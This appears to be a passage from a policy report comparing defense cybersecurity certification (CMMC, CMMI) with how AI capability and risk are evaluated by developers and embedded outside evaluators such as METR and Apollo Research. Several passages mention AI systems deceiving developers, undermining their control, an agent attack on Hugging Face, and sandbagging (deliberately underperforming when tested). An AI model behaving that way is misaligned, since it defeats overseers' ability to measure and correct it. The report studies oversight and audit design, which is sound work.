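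A level 2 team needs at least two certified assessors. The leader must have five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. All team members undergo a government background investigation. The contractor's employees can answer questions and supply documents but are not on the team. This prevents team members from grading their own colleagues, which often happens in CMMI.

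Each firm must assign a certified assessor from outside the assessment team to review every assessment and observe how the team works. The firm then uploads its plans and results to a government database. If the Defense Department doubts a rating, it can send its own assessors. eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities* gives their result precedence over the existing rating, and the contractor can become ineligible for new contracts that require its original level.

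The CMMI Institute's auditors examine how a team reached its rating, whereas the government's assessors produce a second rating. If the department also sent its assessors to randomly chosen contractors, it could measure how often the assessment firms rate too generously.

Government assessors also record a "hash" of each document they use as evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a dispute arises later, an investigator can use the hash to check whether the contractor is presenting the same document the assessors saw.

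A contractor that disagrees with its level 2 result appeals first to the assessment firm. Either side can then appeal the firm's answer to the accreditation body, whose decision is final. Appeals against the government's assessors go to a review team in their own agency within 21 days, and assessors who lose their certification appeal to ISACA. Although several of these appeals begin with the organization that made the decision, a CMMC contractor can get a second body to reconsider its level 2 result, while a CMMI sponsor agrees in advance to accept the institute's decision as final.

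### Why three ISO standards separate these roles

The rule requires the bodies in CMMC to meet standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

**ISO/IEC 17024** is for organizations, such as ISACA, that certify people. Their exams must be fair and test the skills the work requires, and their training business must not influence who passes. A teacher who also decides who passes may be tempted to pass weak students, because failures make the course look bad. The CMMC rule therefore requires ISACA to have different people handle training, testing and certification.

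ISO/IEC 17020 applies to organizations that carry out inspections, which in CMMC are the assessment firms. It requires them to have competent staff, use consistent methods, and protect their findings from commercial pressure.

ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies, which decide whether other organizations are competent to inspect or certify. It bars them from selling the services they accredit or advising on them. If the Cyber AB assessed contractors, it would be competing with the firms it approves, and nobody would supervise its assessments.

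The rule also requires accreditation bodies from an international association to examine the competence of the scheme's own accreditation body, and it lets the Defense Department review that body's decisions.

CMMC began before all these checks were in place. Under the rule, a firm is "authorized" if it meets every condition except the ISO standard, and "accredited" once it meets that too. Authorized firms can already give ratings, and they have 27 months to become accredited.

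The scheme was also late to separate certifying people from approving firms. Inside Cybersecurity reported that an early contract required the accreditation body to put its assessor and training programs in separate business units. The certification organization later became "a wholly owned subsidiary" of the accreditation body, according to Cyber AB's *Cybersecurity Assessor and Instructor Certification Organization*. The two came under different owners only in December 2025, when ISACA took over the certification work.

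ISACA has less power in CMMC than it has over CMMI through the CMMI Institute. In CMMC, ISACA trains and certifies people, but it does not approve firms and cannot change the security requirements. It still has a commercial interest in the rules for assessors. ISACA says candidates can meet one of the entry requirements with either of two certifications it sells, although qualifications from other organizations also count.

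### Rules on conflicts of interest

Individuals and firms that help a contractor prepare for a CMMC assessment must wait three years before taking part in that contractor's level 2 certification assessment. If a consultant designed the payroll unit's password controls in 2026, neither the consultant nor the consultant's firm could assess the unit in 2027. The CMMI code would allow them to assess it if they disclosed the conflict and tried to limit its effects.

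The ban does not stop an assessment firm from advising other contractors. Two firms could therefore prepare clients for each other's assessments, and each might hesitate to fail a client the other had sent. The rule requires everyone in the scheme to avoid the appearance of a conflict, which probably covers a deliberate arrangement, but an informal one would be hard to prove. Firms must keep records for six years of the organizations they have advised, so an investigator can look for a pattern.

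Employees, directors and committee members who leave the accreditation body must wait a year before doing any other CMMC work. Instructors may not work as CMMC consultants while they teach, and certified instructors may not write exam questions or supervise exams.

The accreditation body investigates breaches of its code of conduct, but it must tell the Defense Department about each new case within 72 hours and report the outcome within 15 business days of finishing. It must also show the department its plans for raising money. The CMMI Institute does not appear to give any buyer similar information.

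As in CMMI, however, the contractor pays the firm that assesses it, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. The accreditation body may have a similar reason to be lenient with the firms it approves, because its early agreement with the Defense Department was a no-cost contract and it needed money from somewhere else.

### Too few assessors

CMMC started on November 10, 2025, with a phase in which most contractors assessed themselves. A second phase, due a year later, would have made outside assessments a normal condition for contracts involving more sensitive information.

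By late 2025, there were only 92 approved firms and 633 certified assessors, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Todd Gagnon, who runs the certification program at ISACA, called the number of professionals "nowhere near adequate" in DefenseScoop's *ISACA takes responsibility of training, credentialing CMMC assessors*. ISACA expected to be operating at full capacity by April 2026. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, May 2026) reported that experts wanted thousands of third-party assessors instead of about 100, to shorten waits and lower fees.

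How serious the shortage was depends on how many contractors needed an outside assessment. With at least two assessors per team, 633 people could form at most 316 teams.

| Forecast of demand | Assessments a year | Assessments per team |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth year of the scheme, from a digest of the 2024 rule | 4,452 | 14 |
| 100,000 companies, each assessed every three years | About 33,300 | 105 |

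The first forecast comes from Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), which expected only 135 assessments in the first year. That forecast may leave out small companies, since the digest puts it beside an estimate of 8,350 medium and large ones. The second uses Gagnon's estimate that more than 100,000 companies would eventually need level 2 certification. A team could manage 14 assessments a year, but 105 would mean two every week. There were also probably fewer than 316 teams, because each team needs a leader and not all assessors have enough experience to lead.

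Clients' employees can serve on CMMI appraisal teams, so CMMI needs fewer qualified outsiders. CMMC bans this, which makes its teams more independent but means every assessment needs at least two qualified outsiders.

### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended the second phase, four months before outside assessments were due to become a normal requirement. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), the announcement issued under the department's secondary name, attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote in a memorandum that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more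 suppliers quickly.

The decision also stopped the two later phases. Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government certification from both existing and new contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Firms that had hired and trained assessors for November lost much of their expected work. This is a risk of giving one buyer so much control over a scheme, though the same control had allowed the department to impose stricter rules than the CMMI Institute has.

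The US Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm as much as $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). But it is unclear how much of the cost came from the assessors. CSIS divides a small contractor's costs into paying for the assessment, preparing evidence and fixing security problems. Contractors already had a duty to fix many of those problems, and the suspension did not remove that duty.

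The department's consultation also suggests that assessors' fees were only part of the problem. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, cites Federal News Network's reporting on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect, and some complained about the cost of outside assessments. Suspending those assessments may therefore save contractors much less than the largest estimate implies.

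Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents supported the suspension (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Many of them were companies that stood to save money. Davies also wanted the scheme to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. CMMI's three-year ratings have the same weakness. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, disagreed, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

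By late October, the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems says the options include more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had not approved any of them. The request for consistent guidance suggests that separating the powers did not by itself make assessors interpret the requirements the same way.

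### Legal liability for false ratings

During the suspension, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and some assessments by government staff. A senior official at each contractor must affirm that the company meets the requirements and, for level 2, reaffirm this every year.

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money. Members of a CMMI appraisal team usually have no such incentive to report a false rating.

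Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions two recent settlements over cybersecurity compliance, $4.6 million from MORSE Corp and $875,000 from Georgia Tech Research Corporation. A company can be liable for a false statement about its compliance even if hackers steal nothing. The CMMI Institute accepts almost no liability for its decisions, but a government buyer might still use the False Claims Act against a supplier that lied about its CMMI level to win a contract.

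The act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to make a false claim. An assessment firm could therefore be liable for knowingly selling an undeserved rating, but not for an honest mistake.

Ramish and Prince, both government contracts lawyers, think the suspension may increase contractors' legal risk. A contractor with an outside certificate can defend its score by pointing to the assessors' findings, but one that assessed itself has only its own judgment, which may be poor. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that self-assessment scores had reached a record high even as contractors doubted them. A contractor that submits a score it suspects is wrong will find it difficult to argue later that it made an honest mistake.

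## Who rates the capability of AI systems today

While the Defense Department's outside assessments are suspended, its contractors mostly rate themselves. Developers of advanced AI also usually rate their own systems, and they write most of the scales that describe how capable or dangerous AI systems are. Outside evaluators have gained much more access to these companies since September 2026, but they study risks and safeguards and do not award levels.

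### Scales of general ability

| Scale | Who places a system on it | What fixes the rung |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | The researchers who wrote it | Judgment, expressed as a comparison with people |
| OpenAI's five stages | OpenAI | Announcement |
| Danger thresholds in safety frameworks | The developer | Judgment, informed by tests |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the top 10% of skilled adults, and a Virtuoso system reaches the top 1%. A Superhuman system does better than everyone.

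The scale has separate ratings for narrow and general ability. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the top level for that one task, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the lowest of the five levels for general ability.

The scale defines its levels by percentiles but came without a test to measure them. Suppose an AI system writes payroll software better than 95% of programmers but handles angry clients worse than most account managers. Its general level depends on which tasks count and how many of them it must do well, and Morris and colleagues did not settle either question. They wanted a benchmark to which new tasks could be added over time.

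In March 2026, Google DeepMind divided general ability into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposed testing AI systems on each and comparing the results with those of a sample of adults. The resulting profile would be harder to put in a contract than a single level, but it would show more of a system's strengths and weaknesses.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used tests to give AI systems a single score. They chose ten abilities, weighted them equally, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These scores depend on the chosen weights as well as the test results, and another team could justify different weights.

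OpenAI's scale has no published test, so nobody outside the company can check its ratings. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The last is AI that can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second. A few months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its new o1 models had reached the second stage, which had no pass mark.

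### Danger thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. These thresholds affect companies' decisions more than the general scales do, because crossing one can delay a release or make it more expensive.

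The companies run many tests, but the results rarely establish a model's capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not determined that it had. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about the biological abilities of its ChatGPT agent two months later. A CMMI team that could not decide whether a unit had reached level 3 would not award the level, but a developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should assume the higher level, because that is the more cautious choice.

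Outsiders sometimes help with these decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether a malicious user could bring it up to the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI ran the test and interpreted the result itself, but outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and explained why it rejected others.

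METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closest to giving a second opinion on a threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

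The next reviewers came closer to disputing a level. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can publish that view but cannot reclassify the models, whereas the CMMI Institute can reject a lead appraiser's result.

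### The panel to verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide this alone.

OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early confirmation, at Microsoft's expense. The buyer who would lose from a generous rating is usually absent from a CMMI appraisal, but Microsoft had helped to write the contract and would have had good reason to challenge weak evidence.

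The panel lost most of its purpose in April 2026, when the companies changed the agreement. OpenAI's payments, which are subject to a total cap, now continue until 2030 regardless of its technology's progress, and Microsoft's license runs to 2032. The companies do not appear to have published who would have sat on the panel or what test it would have used. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the panel would have had to decide what counted as "most", the same question *Levels of AGI* left open.

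### What outside evaluators could do before September 2026

Outside organizations have tested AI models before release for several years. OpenAI's tests for GPT-5 included METR's "time horizon", which estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the model's knowledge of virology. Both tests measure ability, but METR's produces a length of time and SecureBio's a score, and neither organization turned its result into an official level.

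OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their findings, and some declined payment. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing and to keep confidential anything they learned from an unreleased model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning. The report examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, so it did not rank the models by ability.

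Testing a finished model also came too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem had arisen long before outsiders would usually have tested the model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

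Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026, and Altman soon promised something similar. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in negotiations both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

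### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six team members have company equipment, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) explains in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from METR's team, including customer data, confidential legal advice and, in most cases, the internal design of its models. The company worries that the design could leak because evaluators also work with its competitors. The rest of METR's staff are kept apart from the team's work for the same reason. Otherwise, Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

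Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. It decides what first-tier evaluators may see and must approve what they publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has the widest access and the same publication rights as the second.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified, so readers can learn that something was removed but not what it was.

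For METR's first large study inside Anthropic, a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of this work took place before the October terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The team could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

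The study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Readers therefore have to base much of their confidence in the estimate on their trust in METR. Buyers who rely on a CMMI rating do not see the evidence either, but the CMMI Institute's auditors can ask for it. No similar body routinely checks METR's reading of what Anthropic removed.

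### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has its own agreement and subject.

| Assessor | Main subject | Team or length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information. |
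| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and later its monitoring systems | Two assessments planned | Under OpenAI's general rules, which include disclosure periods |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Not stated | Findings as the work proceeds, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

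OpenAI gives assessors what it thinks each evaluation needs, which can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as saying the first assessments focus on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. None of the four assessors has been asked to say how capable a model is.

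Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and will report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It can also ask for redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Disputes can go to the same committee, so the final appeal is within OpenAI's organization.

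Apollo Research can likewise explain how restrictions affected its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the arrangement. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But if an employee tells the assessors something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the assessors can report that it declined.

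A CMMI team also keeps interviews confidential, to protect the staff it interviews. OpenAI's rule also protects the company, because an employee's account of a problem may never become public if the company will not confirm it and no document records it.

Several researchers thought the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Still, a contract that lets assessors publish without OpenAI approving their conclusions,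 and state the limits on their work, is clearly better than the terms OpenAI disclosed a year earlier.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. Its own arrangements only partly meet this standard, because it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with many contributors, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic is discussing a trial in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for some of the work. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and a place to work from OpenAI, but no other compensation.

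Goodfire is in a more awkward position. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment is much like contract work for OpenAI, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. That work may be useful, but it is closer to a CMMI consultant's job than to a lead appraiser's.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were subject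 to the rules for financial auditors.

METR's record is some evidence that these ties don't make it lenient. It publicly criticized Anthropic's survey and suggested that models might have crossed a threshold. In another review of the same August report, it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Gyges's point about authority is harder to rebut, because the companies choose their evaluators and can end the arrangements. A lead appraiser also depends on the client for work, but answers to an institute that can take away the appraiser's certificate.

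The evaluators also have no common standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature while companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. An embedded evaluator has to work out with the company what question to answer, without the numbered list of practices and the rulebook that a lead appraiser has.

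### What the law asks of evaluators

The European Union's AI Act makes developers responsible for most of the evaluation. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

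The act also creates a scientific panel to advise the Commission. Its members must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers, but the act does not require them to pass an exam or hold a license.

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act goes further on outside testing. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none. The second exception allows for a shortage of evaluators like the one in the defense cybersecurity scheme.

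California requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to release the most advanced systems without taking part. The bill would make the government responsible for the testing but would not license individual evaluators. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

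### Existing credentials

Three credentials sound as if they might fill this gap.

| Credential | Who holds it | What the holder examines |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | An individual auditor | How an organization governs, runs and controls its AI |
| Accreditation that uses ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification body | Whether an organization's system for managing AI meets a standard |
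| CMMI AIM lead appraiser | An individual appraiser | How well an organization governs and uses AI |

ISACA launched its AI audit credential in 2025 for people who already hold a recognized auditing qualification. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and auditing tools. An auditor who passes should be able to find out whether a bank tests its loan model for errors and who reviews the results. The exam does not cover how to design a test of how well the model performs compared with skilled people.

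ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organizations under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage AI responsibly. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A customer could reasonably take the certificate as evidence that the company had policies for managing AI and followed them, but not as evidence of how capable Claude was.

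The CMMI Institute's AI Maturity model is the newest of the three. The institute's published appraisal totals end in 2025, before the model's release, so they cannot show how many organizations have used it. If the payroll unit adopted an AI system to write its code, an AIM appraisal could examine how the unit chose the system, checked its output and trained its staff. The unit could do these things well or badly regardless of how capable the system is. An appraiser can earn the credential without showing any ability to tell a mediocre system from an excellent one.

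## Which parts of the lead appraiser system would work for AI capability levels

No existing credential for AI auditors tests whether the holder can measure what an AI system can do, so a profession that awarded AI capability levels would have to start with that skill. It could borrow some of its other features from CMMI.

| Part of the system | CMMI's version | Verdict for AI capability levels |
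|---|---|---|
| Thing rated | A unit of an organization | Fails. A level has to describe one version of a system, with its tools and settings. |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Needs changing. Test results would do most of the work. |
| Sampling | A computer draws projects | Carries over, with tasks in place of projects. |
| Assessor training | Courses, exams and one observed appraisal | Needs changing. Assessors should also rate systems whose ability the examiner already knows. |
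| Payment | The rated organization chooses and pays | Fails. There are so few developers that an assessor could not afford to lose one. |
| Audit | The institute reviews records and audits some appraisals | Carries over and works better, because an auditor can repeat the test. |
| Publication | Optional, and only for accepted ratings | Needs changing. The public should see every attempt. |
| Expiry | After two or three years | Fails. A system can change within weeks. |

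### What the level would describe

Besides a model, an AI product usually includes standing instructions, filters, search tools and software that may send some requests to a cheaper model. Changes in these parts, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "configuration drift", can alter how a product behaves even if the model stays the same. Two customers who buy the same model may therefore have systems of quite different ability.

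*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) calls for outside evaluators to tie each finding to a particular version and use of an AI system. The record would list the tools, the data, the intended users and anything the evaluators left out. The finding would not apply to the developer, the brand or the next version. This would prevent the AI equivalent of a supplier advertising a CMMI level for the whole company after a team examined only one office.

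Brundage, who works at the research institute AVERI, and his co-authors prefer audits of the whole company. A developer may have unreleased research models, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could assess the best-known product correctly and miss a more dangerous system. This is a good argument for auditing a company's safety, but a customer choosing software needs to know about the product it will use. A regulator who wants to know how capable a company's best system is would need a level for each system and a complete list of systems.

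Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 involves a few weeks of testing, while level 4 involves continuous checks that could expose deliberate deception. The levels do not measure capability, so a level 4 audit could conclude that a system is incompetent.

### Evidence and sampling

Different assessors can give an AI system the same task as often as necessary, whereas a CMMI appraisal team cannot make an organization repeat last year's project for a second team to judge. Measuring how often AI assessors agree would therefore be fairly cheap. Researchers have seldom measured this for CMMI. Brundage and colleagues want agreement rates published as a measure of audit quality.

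Documents and interviews would still have some use. Training records can show whether the developer trained the system on the test questions, and an employee might mention a stronger version that the assessor has not seen.

CMMI's random sampling would suit AI even better than it suits projects. An assessor could keep a secret bank of 5,000 tasks and draw a new set for each assessment. The developer should not have the lead appraiser's power to reject a draw. It should not see the tasks in advance either, because it could train its system to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep test material or train on it. They also suggest that assessors hide markers in the material to detect later whether a model has learned it.

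### A rating worked through

Suppose an AI capability level for payroll programming requires a system to succeed at 80% of the tasks in the bank. The assessor draws 100 tasks, and the system passes 84. The result is above 80%, but another 100 tasks might have given a lower score. A simple formula estimates the uncertainty:

Standard error = √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100) = 0.037

95% interval = 0.84 ± 1.96 × 0.037, or about 77% to 91%

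The true success rate could plausibly be 78%, so the test has not established the level. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the rate is above 80% can work out how many tasks (n) that would take at the same success rate:

0.84 − 1.645 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ n) > 0.80

The answer is about 228 tasks. With only 100 tasks, the system would have to pass 86. (These are approximations, and more exact methods require slightly more.)

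Even 228 tasks may be too few to be fair to the developer. A system with a true rate of 84% would score below 84% about half the time and so miss the level it deserves. To raise its chance of getting that level to 80%, the assessor would need between 500 and 600 tasks. If an expert took half an hour to grade each answer, 600 answers would take 300 hours. That would be expensive but possible, whereas no CMMI team could examine 600 projects.

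The right response to an uncertain result depends on what the level is for. A score of 84 out of 100 would not earn a certificate of competence, but it would justify applying the safeguards if the level marked a dangerous ability.

### What more tasks cannot settle

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks were really 20 problems in five versions each. A system that failed one version would often fail the others. If results on versions of the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tasks would provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 72% and 96%.

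The choice of tasks matters even more. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks were routine and 40 were difficult, and the system passed 57 of the routine ones and 27 of the difficult ones.

| Share of routine tasks in the test | Share of difficult tasks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | 84% |
| 30% | 70% | 76% |

The system is equally good in every row, but it would miss the level in the last one. Statistics cannot determine the right mix of work, so someone has to decide which work the level should represent. A firm that mostly updates tax tables would choose differently from one that designs new payroll systems.

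The result also depends on how hard the assessor tries to draw out the system's ability, a process researchers call elicitation. In an invented example, one assessor asks each question once and gets 70 correct answers, a second lets the system run its own code and gets 84, and a third also allows five attempts and gets 91. All three could be honest and careful. The definition of each level therefore has to specify the instructions, tools, number of attempts and computing power. If these are too limited, the rating will understate what a determined user could achieve.

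A pass shows that an AI system can do a task, but a system that can do it may still fail if the assessor uses the wrong approach. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit at their lowest assurance level would miss abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. They also recommend testing for dangerous abilities on versions without safeguards, because a system that refuses to do a task may still be able to do it.

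AI systems may also recognize a test and behave differently, as people do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 hospitals in England, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods. An AI system might instead do worse on purpose, to avoid crossing a danger threshold. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) say auditors should investigate this "sandbagging" with access to the model's internals. Adding more tasks will not help if the system recognizes all of them as tests, because the larger sample only makes a misleading score look more precise. Assessors could make the tasks resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, but those records often contain customers' private information.

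### Training and checking assessors

Inspectors in other fields disagree a lot without good training. In one study that Raji and colleagues describe, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, in which an examiner gives the evaluator a case whose answer the examiner already knows. Where possible, evaluators would receive some of these cases in their routine work without knowing they were tests. The lead appraiser route has nothing similar. For AI, an examiner could prepare a system that solves certain problems only when it has the right tool, then see which assessors discover that it can solve them. This would test skill at elicitation,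 which a multiple-choice exam can hardly measure.

An oversight body could also check finished ratings by having a second assessor repeat them, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way of inspecting audits. In the payroll example, chance alone would rarely make the scores on two tests of 228 tasks each differ by more than about seven percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the assessors had used different setups or graded differently, or that the system had changed. The CMMI Institute's auditors have no comparable figure for identifying ratings that look wrong.

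Kalkar and colleagues want the oversight body to review high-stakes evaluations, those that attract credible complaints, and some chosen at random. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported work at their own expense, and those with serious or repeated failures could not take new assignments.

### Who should pay

Evidence from other fields counts heavily against letting developers choose and pay their assessors. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient toward factories they had inspected before.

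The problem would be worse for AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, while a lead appraiser who loses one client can look for another among thousands. In other fields, an audit firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could stay below those limits. They suggest payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy as alternatives, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which would work best.

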